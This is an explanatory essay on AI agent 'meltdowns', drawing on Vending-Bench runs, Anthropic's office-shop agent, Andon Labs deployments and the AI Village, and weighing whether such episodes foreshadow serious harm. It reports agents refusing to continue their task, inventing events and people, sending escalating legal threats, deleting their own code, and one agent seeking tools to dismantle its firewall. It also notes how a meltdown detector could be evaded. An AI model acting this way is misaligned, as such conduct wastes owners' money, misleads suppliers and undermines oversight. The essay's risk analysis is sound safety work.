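# AI agent meltdowns: harmless curiosities or precursors of serious harm?

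## What is an agent meltdown, and what did the best-known ones look like?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers and place orders, and often leave them to work alone for hours or days. During such long runs, some agents have responded to a late delivery or a small charge with hundreds of messages of threats, despair or repetition, and left the job undone. Researchers call such an episode a meltdown. In the best-known one, from early 2025, an agent running a simulated vending machine wrote to the FBI to report its $2 daily fee as a cybercrime.

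### How an agent works, and how it breaks down

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools and writes a small program around it. The model can then request an action by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as the name of an email tool followed by an address and a message. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. An agent that runs a shop might call one tool to read its bank balance, another to email a supplier and another to end the day. The model runs again before each call.

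The model carries only text between those passes, so anything it needs to know about earlier steps must be in its input. The input has a maximum length, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). A job that covers months of simulated time produces far more text than fits. Developers usually cut off the oldest text and give the agent note-taking tools, so that it can store a supplier's address, for example, and look it up later. As a result, much of what the model reads at each step is text that it wrote itself. If it wrongly wrote on Monday that the goods had arrived, Tuesday's input contains that statement alongside the real emails, and nothing marks it as a mistake.

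*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of how agents perform as tasks get longer, defines a meltdown as a change from coherent (if incorrect) progress to incoherent behaviour, in which the agent repeats the same tool calls, contradicts what it observed earlier or invents tool results. Most agent mistakes are ordinary errors, not meltdowns. For example, an agent selling drinks may order the wrong one or price it too low while still working coherently on its task.

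The definition has to be slightly wider to cover the vending machine cases, because some of those agents stayed fluent and busy while dealing with a crisis that did not exist. So a meltdown is a lasting loss of coherent work on the task, in which the agent loops, despairs or pursues an imagined crisis. An escalation is a run of increasingly drastic messages or actions, out of proportion to the problem that set it off. The two often occur together, but an agent can also melt down without escalating.

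Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the onset of a meltdown automatically. Their detector computes the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Five calls to one tool give H = 0, and five calls to five different tools give the maximum, log 5. The detector reports a meltdown at the first step where H exceeds a threshold and has also risen by a set amount since the previous window. This catches an agent switching erratically between tools, but it misses one stuck on a single tool, even though they list looping as a symptom. A separate rule stops exact repetitions, but an agent that keeps using one tool with varying content, such as a slightly angrier email every morning, could evade both checks.

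### The vending machine test

The famous cases come from *Vending-Bench*, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Each step of the test is easy, and only its length makes it hard. The agent runs one vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, and goes bankrupt if it cannot pay that fee for ten days in a row.

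To earn money, the agent has to find wholesalers through a search engine, order products by email and wait a few days for delivery. It relies on a sub-agent, a second agent that simulates physical work, to stock the machine, set prices, collect the cash and report the machine's inventory. It also has tools for checking its storage and bank balance. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and another tool skips to the next morning.

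All of this happens in a sandbox, a test environment where an agent's actions cannot reach real people, money or systems. The agent's searches go to a real search engine, but its emails are never delivered. If it writes to a real wholesaler, a different model, GPT-4o, drafts a plausible reply from public information about that firm. Customer purchases are simulated with a formula. GPT-4o supplies a reference price, a typical sales volume and a price sensitivity for each product, and the program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and random noise.

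Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. A typical run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. At each step the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could write notes to three databases with no set size limit. Whenever it replied in plain text without calling a tool, the program sent it a fixed message telling it to continue its mission by using its tools.

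The score was final net worth, counting cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. One human volunteer, who worked through a chat interface for five hours, finished with $844.05. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, the best result of any model. In its best run, it kept track of stock and average daily sales, and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human never did. The same model also had the most notorious meltdown.

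### The run that ended with the FBI

The shortest of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong after a trivial mistake. The agent ordered stock, received an email with an expected delivery date, and treated the goods as delivered as soon as that date came, though they were still on their way. When it told the sub-agent to fill the machine, it got errors because there was nothing in storage to load.

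The agent could probably have solved the problem by waiting a few hours, but it wrote as if the whole system had failed. It had also misunderstood a rule of the game and assumed that ten days without a sale would end the business. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure, including a way to reach the chief executive, but the support team it was looking for did not exist. Three messages later it emailed an "Executive Team" to warn of imminent collapse, and at message 245 it sent a final notice that the business was closing.

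The simulation gave the agent no way to close the business, so the fee kept coming out of its account, as Petersson explained in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality* (June 2026). The agent interpreted the next $2 charge as theft from a business that no longer existed. At message 311 it sent an emergency notice about unauthorized fees to "All Departments". At message 359 it addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with the heading "URGENT: ESCALATION TO FBI CYBER CRIMES DIVISION".

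No answer came because Backlund and Petersson had not programmed one. At message 390 the program sent its usual reminder to continue the mission, and at 391 the agent refused. It wrote that the business was dead, that all assets now belonged to the FBI, and that any further message would get the same reply. Its later replies were stranger. In message 411 it wrote a mock entry in a federal crime database, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In message 430 it cited the laws of physics as authority for the business being "metaphysically impossible". In message 471 it wrote a stage direction announcing complete silence. The run went on for another six hundred messages, and the last reply, number 1,076, is blank.

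The mock crime report also lists $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". The $24 was twelve daily fees, out of the original $500. By its own figures, the agent could have kept paying the fee for another 238 days.

Claude never contacted the FBI, though retellings often have it "calling the FBI". CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* (2025) confirms that the emails were never sent. The article attributes the run to Claudius, but that is the nickname of a later agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, that ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes that agent.

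The test's set-up seems to have contributed to the agent's later, more bizarre messages, but not to the early ones. Someone who writes to the executives of a real company has some chance of an answer, but this agent got silence, and later the same automatic reminder over and over. One of the podcast's hosts plausibly suggested that the repetition itself did damage, because the agent tries to quit, gets charged, tries to quit again, and reads all of it back each time. But the agent had already wrongly assumed a delivery, misread the bankruptcy rule and announced a closure before the first reminder in the published excerpts.

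### Threats, silence and a recovery

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, produced the clearest escalation. The agent had ordered goods from a supplier named Adrian Everett. It checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. The goods later arrived, but the agent did not check again and emailed Everett every day, threatening legal action. The first notices gave him 30 days to respond, and later ones shortened the deadline, eventually to one second.

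The one-second notice had the subject line "FINAL 1-SECOND NOTICE: COMPLETE FINANCIAL RESTORATION OR TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION". The agent demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund for the order, $154 for 77 days of fees, and at least $30,500 for the "total business destruction". The dispute was imaginary, and the claim was more than a hundred times the size of the disputed order.

The agent then turned to its sub-agent, which could stock a vending machine and change the prices. At message 1,319 the agent told it to prepare a "nuclear legal intervention", with a small claims filing, a press release and a social media campaign. By message 1,781 the agent was calling the intervention quantum instead of nuclear and had raised its damages claim to $54,520.50.

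The worst run by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, began with the same kind of mistake. The agent assumed that goods still in transit had been delivered, and it looked for someone who could fix the problem. Later it lost the ability to call tools. At message 758 it wrote, in an ordinary sentence, that it would now advance to the next day using the relevant tool, but the program only responds to the proper format. After the reminder, it wrote much the same sentence again, and this continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. The agent's behavior never escalated, but the result for the vending business was just as bad.

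Google's Gemini models tended to write gloomy messages. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and gave no useful response for hundreds of messages. At message 970, it wrote a plea for something to do, offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began to describe itself in the third person as a listless agent staring into a digital void.

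Oddly, the agent recovered by telling this story. In the narration, it checked its inbox and, at message 1,081, noticed from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It told the sub-agent to try again, the restocking worked, and the agent made some sales. Backlund and Petersson report that a few other runs also recovered, but that agents rarely did so once they had gone off on a tangent.

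Some failures are borderline cases. The second-shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run also went badly because the agent did not understand how to stock the machine, but this time it blamed the location. It researched permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other sites. None of this helped, but each step followed sensibly from the wrong diagnosis, so the run looks more like a long ordinary error than a meltdown.

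Words such as "despair" and "begged" describe the style of the messages. Backlund and Petersson put "stressed" in quotation marks when they describe the Sonnet agent, which is sensible because they had only its output as evidence.

### What set the runs off

The meltdowns begin in much the same way, though their dramatic endings differ. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. At the start of that day, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might come later in the day. It sent the sub-agent to restock, got an error, and tried to solve a problem that would have resolved itself. A person would have waited for the arrival email or checked the storage again in the afternoon.

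Removing the $2 daily fee, which seems to be the obvious source of pressure, did not increase sales when Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model got stuck in loops, repeatedly waiting for the next day.

A small mistake turned into weeks of lost work because the agents did not go back and check it. Khanal and colleagues found signs of the same problem in very different work, such as editing code and processing documents. One model they tested, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to about four short ones and errors are independent, the model should complete about 33% (0.758⁴) of long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors that cause further errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to keep it. Long tasks may also be harder at each step, so the shortfall alone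 doesn't prove this explanation, but the explanation fits the vending machine runs well.

The agents may have broken down because their memory, which was limited to 30,000 tokens, had filled up. Backlund and Petersson checked this by comparing the day each model's memory became full with the day it stopped selling. Their averages for each model were as follows.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) |
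|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50 |
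| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input cannot be the only explanation.

The conclusion is right, but the correlation is poor support for it. It is calculated from only nine averages and depends heavily on the one for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are also identical, as they would be if the row came from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that memory was to blame, though. An agent that writes little each day gets through more days before its memory fills, and also more days before anything else happens to it, so the two figures would tend to rise together anyway.

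The gaps between the columns are better evidence on whether full memory caused the failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse than those with less, which is hard to explain if they were failing because they ran out of memory.

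It does suggest that the amount of text alone can hurt, and Backlund has since moved toward that view. In the Latent Space interview, he said that almost the main lesson of the first test was that very full context windows made the models crash, at a time when AI companies were not yet training for long contexts. The two positions are partly compatible. A full memory did not trigger the breakdowns on any particular day, but once an agent had written many pages about fraud and collapse, those pages were most of what it had to read.

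### Models that are now history

These models have been retired or are scheduled for shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, and its active models now include Claude Fable 5.2, which is several generations newer. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o3-mini. Andon Labs has also replaced the test with a version that adds adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Backlund reports that current models get through the full simulated year.

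Were these runs harmless curiosities, produced by weak models in a closed simulation, or an early look at what agents may do when the money, the passwords and the people they deal with are real? And what does the answer mean for which tools people give agents and how long they leave them unsupervised?

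## What do the two views claim, and what would count as a precursor?

Few people hold either view in its extreme form. Those who call meltdowns harmless usually mean that the fault is minor and engineers can fix it, and those who see them as a warning usually admit that the episodes so far did little damage. The two sides disagree about what will happen as companies give agents more money, more access and less supervision.

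### The case that meltdowns are harmless

In the summer of 2025, a programmer asked Google's Gemini to build a compiler in the code editor Cursor and walked away from the computer. Gemini got stuck on a bug. By the time the programmer came back, Gemini had written that it was going to have a "complete and total mental breakdown" and repeated "I am a disgrace" as many as 86 times, according to Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that Google had already shipped updates to address it.

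Kilpatrick did not spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A model trained on human writing has plenty of text by frustrated programmers in its training data. Because its own output also becomes part of its input, one line of self-reproach makes another more likely. On this account, the despair is a symptom of a software fault.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, make a more careful argument about the evidence. They compare some current AI research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They criticize research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, but much of their argument applies to meltdowns too.

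In one of the ape researchers' stories, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", which looked like she had invented a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. "Water bird" had seemed impressive partly because nobody had counted the meaningless combinations.

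The email to the FBI has the same appeal. People retell it because it is funny, but it came from one of five runs by one model. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. The only way to find out whether the player is a cheat or made one mistake is to watch more points. They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition, and avoid words that imply beliefs and intentions without good grounds.

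This is a good reason to distrust a single transcript, but not to believe that agents are safe. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because the risks may be serious. They also concede that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly.

Support also comes from Lukas Petersson, even though his company, Andon Labs, produced the vending machine test. In the Latent Space interview, he discussed a later experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled a small household robot. The robot's charger did not work, and as the battery ran down, the model wrote "therapy notes" and a musical about its trouble docking. Newer models reacted less strongly. Petersson said worrying behaviour that is improving is "not super interesting". He was more concerned about lying and price-fixing, which Andon Labs had seen increase in recent Claude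 models. Both are strategic misconduct, in which an agent breaks rules coherently to reach its goal, and both can happen without a meltdown.

### The case that meltdowns are a warning

Andon Labs sounded more worried in August 2025. By then it had put agents in charge of seven real vending machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes one deployment in which two agents ran the daily business and a third acted as chief executive. Some customers wanted refunds, but Andon's staff, who handled these manually, did not respond for a while. After about half an hour, the chief executive agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was writing in capital letters about an "empire nuclear payment apocalypse". It also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks.

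Andon Labs reports that many models drift into this language as they read their own messages and those of other agents. In extreme cases, the agents treat everything as so urgent that they stop using their tools efficiently. The company concluded that escalation poses a serious risk where agents have more freedom or where a misunderstanding could be dangerous. It also reported that no agent had taken power-seeking actions, despite the talk of empires.

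Anthropic came to a similar position after a two-day incident at its office shop. On 31 March 2025, Claudius, the agent running the shop, invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find other restocking services, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which security had told it the episode was a prank.

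Anthropic was concerned that the same mishap would matter more if agents ran many businesses, especially because agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. Many could then fail at once, whereas human shopkeepers usually make mistakes independently. Anthropic explicitly declined to predict from one example that the economy would be full of agents having identity crises.

This argument works if an agent keeps its tools while it is in this state and the damage has stayed small only because of the circumstances, even if the distress is rare or not real. Claudius's email tool, for instance, could not send real emails, and Andon's staff were reading the messages. Some episodes have already included destructive actions, which the label "looping bug" leaves out. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* mentions a case from June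 2025 in which Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more, and then deleted all the code files it had created.

### What safety engineers mean by a precursor

Both sides use "warning sign" loosely, but nuclear engineers have a stricter concept, the precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to find precursors at nuclear power plants. The NRC describes them as the events most likely to have led to severe damage to the reactor core "if additional failures had occurred".

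The worst US reactor accident had a precursor, an earlier event that followed much of the same path. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators got the plant safely under control. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, but the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

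The NRC puts a number on this, the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what actually went wrong:

P(core damage | the event that occurred)

To calculate it, analysts start with a computer model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core. They mark the equipment that actually failed as failed, assume everything else is as reliable as usual, and allow for repairs the crew could have made. As an invented example, suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each fails one time in a hundred, and damage requires all three to fail. The chance of damage is normally one in a million, but it rises to one in ten thousand if one safeguard has already failed.

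According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³). The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was exactly at the one-in-a-thousand threshold. If a fault goes undiscovered and triggers nothing, such as a broken backup pump, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They use a higher threshold for some reactor shutdowns, so that a routine one with all the safety equipment working does not count.

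How dramatic an event looks is a poor guide to how much it matters. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire took 41 minutes to put out. The NRC did not count this as a precursor in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), because the estimated chance of core damage was 6 in a million, below the threshold of 18 in a million for a shutdown at that plant. But it did provisionally count a backup generator that failed a test at Waterford in October. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and only nine described precursors.

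An event with a ridiculous cause can still be dangerous. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the probability of core damage, given the fire, at 0.4.

The seriousness of a meltdown therefore depends on how many further things would have had to go wrong to cause serious harm, and how likely each of them was. It matters little that the agent's messages are funny. For an agent, the equivalent number would be the probability of a serious loss given this meltdown in this deployment, which depends as much on the deployment as on the transcript. The vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI had little money and a few simple tools. Even if its email had been real, it would probably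 only have puzzled an official. The probability would be much higher if an agent with access to a company's bank account had sent the same messages.

A sandbox event can be a precursor even if nothing could have got out, but calling it one requires an estimate of how likely a similar agent is to meet a similar problem with real tools. The NRC made this kind of estimate for an event in September 1979, when a hurricane cut off outside power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida and a backup generator failed. The reactor was already shut down, which made the event much less dangerous. The analysts assumed a 0.75 probability that the same thing could have happened with the reactor running, and counted it as a significant precursor. People who cite a sandbox episode as a warning would currently have to guess the equivalent probability, because nobody has a model of agent failures comparable to the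 NRC's models of nuclear plants.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who call meltdowns precursors may be making a statistical claim, a claim about near misses, or a claim about a lasting disposition.

The statistical claim is that the number of meltdowns predicts the number of serious losses. This idea has a long history in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Later safety researchers, such as Fred Manuele in a 2011 review of Heinrich's work, rejected that conclusion because minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. For example, preventing cut fingers and twisted ankles does little to prevent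 falls from roofs.

Agents could easily follow the same pattern. If the most harmful failures come from calm, well-written mistakes, then a model that never rants may still be dangerous, and counting rants would be as poor a guide to serious harm as counting cut fingers. Even the NRC's count of carefully selected events can mislead, because two of the 74 precursors the agency identified between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. Establishing the statistical claim would require showing that the models that melt down most often in tests also cause the largest losses in use.

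A near miss is an event where one barrier prevented the harm, and a single well-documented case can establish that one occurred. Andon Labs describes two candidates. In one, a customer pretended to have a million-dollar budget for new language-processing algorithms, and the vending machine's agent wrote an email asking MIT about licensing some. A human reviewer stopped the email. In the other, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The order never went through because a person had to complete every purchase.

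The MacBook case is a near miss, since without the purchasing step the company could have lost a lot of money. The MIT email would only have been embarrassing. But neither agent was having a meltdown; both were gullible but coherent. The cases are good evidence for keeping a person in the loop, but only weak evidence that despair or rage leads to losses. For a meltdown to count as a near miss, the agent would have to attempt something costly during it, with only one barrier in the way.

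The claim about disposition is that a meltdown reveals a tendency of the model that will appear again in other settings. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) go a long way toward answering the question about the tennis player for one kind of behaviour. They gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. They collected about 4,000 responses per model, and another model scored each response for expressed frustration from 0 to 10.

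More than 70% of eight-round conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism but stayed coherent. So the despair in Google's models is a repeatable pattern, and the loop Kilpatrick described was probably an example of it.

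Soligo and colleagues also found evidence that the pattern comes from the training that turns a base model, which is trained only to predict text, into an assistant. The base versions of Gemma and two rival models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. When the researchers had the models continue a response from a neutral opening, the assistant version of Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo.

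This supports the disposition claim, but the same paper also suggests that the disposition doesn't have to persist. The researchers trained Gemma to prefer the calm response in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Reassuring the model in the prompt had worked much less well, leaving 10.5% of responses at 5 or above.

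This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Soligo and colleagues warn that in more capable models, removing the expressions of distress without dealing with the causes might not be enough. Second, the models in the main experiment were answering puzzles in a chat, with no money to spend or files to delete, so the scores measure what a model writes rather than the actions an agent's owner mainly cares about.

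### Putting the disagreement into a formula

A rough formula makes it easier to see where the two sides differ:

expected loss = runs × chance of an escalation × chance that it includes an outward action × chance that the action gets through × chance that it is not stopped in time × loss

Expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions. An outward action, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a supplier, affects something beyond the agent's own text. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. For example, the chance that an action gets through applies only to actions that an escalating agent attempts.

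Here is a worked example in which every figure is invented. A company runs an agent 1,000 times. The agent escalates in 2% of runs, which makes 20 escalations, and half of those include an outward action. Nothing blocks the actions, so all ten get through. Staff notice and stop nine of them in time. The tenth costs $5,000, so the expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5,000

Now suppose a person has to approve each action, and wrongly lets 5% through. The fourth factor falls from 1 to 0.05, and the expected loss falls to $250. Suppose instead that there is no approval step and the action is fast, like an instant payment, so staff are too late 80% of the time. The expected loss rises to $40,000. With both the approval step and the fast payment, it is $2,000. The approval step cuts the loss by the same proportion in both cases because the person sees the action before it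 happens, whereas monitoring only helps if staff have time to react.

The two sides have different expectations for almost every factor.

| Factor | Invented value | Harmless view | Precursor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | Doesn't matter if the other factors are small | Will grow quickly |
| Chance of an escalation | 0.02 | Small, and falling in newer models | May stay higher in long runs and under pressure |
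| Chance of an outward action | 0.5 | Small, because the episodes are mostly talk | Grows as agents get more tools |
| Chance that it gets through | 1 | Small, because the episodes happen in tests | Small only where someone has built a barrier |
| Chance that it is not stopped in time | 0.1 | Small, because ranting is easy to spot | Large for fast actions |
| Loss | $5,000 | Small, as in a vending business | Grows with the money and credentials involved |

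The harmless view has the best evidence on the chance of an escalation, but that chance alone can't settle the argument, because the expected loss also depends on the number of runs. If the chance falls from 2% to 0.2% while the company goes from 1,000 runs to 10,000, the expected loss is still $5,000. Google's figure of less than 1 percent also leaves out volume. It is a share of all Gemini traffic, most of which is presumably not long agent runs, and even a small share of that much traffic can be many episodes.

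On the other hand, people who worry about meltdowns can't rely only on the growing number of agents, because if any one factor is close to zero, so is the product. An agent that rants for a thousand messages but never uses a tool wastes computing time and does little other harm.

The formula also leaves out how the losses are distributed. An average of $5,000 could come from a hundred incidents that cost $5,000 each, or from ninety-nine that cost nothing and one that costs $500,000. The NRC's records look more like the second case. Anthropic's worry about agents with similar underlying models is also about distribution. If a thousand agents share a weakness and meet the same trigger on the same day, the average loss over many years may be no higher than if they had failed separately. But the failures happen together, and the people who are supposed to catch them can only deal with a few at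 a time.

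## Do agents in a meltdown act on their words?

In the run where it emailed the FBI, the agent wrote that it had surrendered all its assets to the bureau. It almost certainly hadn't, because soon afterwards it still listed $476 as "under attack", and $476 is also the lowest final net worth that Backlund and Petersson report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent did send the email, using a tool call, and nobody received it only because the simulation delivers no mail.

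Tool calls therefore offer a fairly clean test of the claim that escalation is only talk. An agent that puts something into a tool call, instead of just saying it in a plain reply, has acted, even if the tool then does nothing.

### A crisis the agent could do nothing about

By this test, the chief executive agent at Andon Labs' real vending machines did very little when it wrote of an "empire nuclear payment apocalypse". Apart from the useless notes and tasks, Andon Labs mentions no actions, such as payments or outside emails. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent had no tool to issue the refunds behind the supposed catastrophe, and only Andon's staff could do so.

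Andon Labs had used six models across its machines by then, and agents often drifted furthest into grandiose language when writing to each other. Their internal messages were consistently longer and less professional than messages to customers, even without a crisis. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and forecast more than $500 a month at "zero risk". The chief executive agent replied that this meant "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

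Since the worst-affected agents used their tools less efficiently, the main practical effect of the escalation was that they got less done.

The agents also never acted on their talk of empires. Andon Labs saw no agent collect sensitive information from customers, refuse maintenance or resist being shut down. In the deployment with a chief executive, the agents worked together for months, and no operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep its superior. This is decent evidence against the idea that an agent writing like a dictator will behave like one, though it comes from a small business whose staff watched the agents closely.

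The agents did more damage when they were cheerful. The email to MIT and the $5 MacBooks came from agents that were being too helpful. Neither case was a meltdown, and a person stopped both. In a third case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000.

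An alarmed message from the agent ended the Happy Hour. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent sent Andon Labs an "URGENT FINANCIAL ALERT" comparing about $493,000 in costs with $40 in revenue, and asked whether it should revise the orders. It later cancelled them. The tone resembles that of the payment apocalypse, but here the agent had a real problem and asked the right people about it.

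### What the simulated agents tried to do

The actions in the known meltdowns fall into four kinds: messages to outsiders, abandonment of the work, useless internal notes, and use of money or credentials. The simulated vending machine runs include many of the first two kinds. The Sonnet agent wrote to imaginary executives and to the FBI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier every day. Both agents and several others stopped running the business.

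Haiku also tried to do what it had threatened, since it issued its order to prepare a "nuclear legal intervention" as a tool call. The attempt failed because the agent's only assistant was a vending machine attendant.

No published trace shows an agent spending money during a meltdown. Haiku's funds ran down because of the daily fee. The lack of spending somewhat supports the harmless view, because these agents were able to spend. They bought stock by emailing a wholesaler a list of products, a delivery address and an account number to charge, so an agent that was sending furious emails every day already had the tool it needed to make a payment.

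### Meltdowns on the open internet

The AI Village is a harder test because its agents are not in a sandbox. The nonprofit Sage runs the project and gives each agent a computer, an email account and internet access. The agents, which are built on different companies' models, share a group chat and work on goals that the staff set, such as raising money for charity, while the public watches online.

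In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was competing in a contest to sell merchandise when it concluded that its computer was failing. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a public website. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, quotes the agent describing itself as "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and hoping that someone from the project would see the page. The editor's notes in AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* attribute most of the failures to the agent's own misclicks. The agent finished last, with four orders and $22 in profit.

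So at least one distress message from an agent has reached the public. It did no harm. But according to the editor's notes, the agent had emailed the project's helpdesk before publishing the plea and ignored the reply, which is worrying. Getting no reply may have made the FBI run worse, but replying to an agent doesn't reliably help. In its one-second notice, Haiku called the supplier's response "DELIBERATELY EVASIVE", which suggests that the simulated supplier had answered too.

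The same agent went further in June 2026. It had spent weeks writing about a hostile adversary inside its computer and had composed a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, counts 58 reports of "systemic hostile attacks" in a week when the agent was supposed to be playing a text adventure game. The agent then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto, and interpreted its difficulties as a blockade.

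On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by searching for software to control its computer's firewall, which filters network connections, and announced that it had found "potential tools to dismantle the firewall". The other agents urged it to stop and test the connection first. The tests worked, and the blocked connections turned out to be normal. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the agent changed its mind nine minutes after the intervention began. Later that day it installed Hyphanet, although several of its helpers first garbled the commands by typing into its terminal at once.

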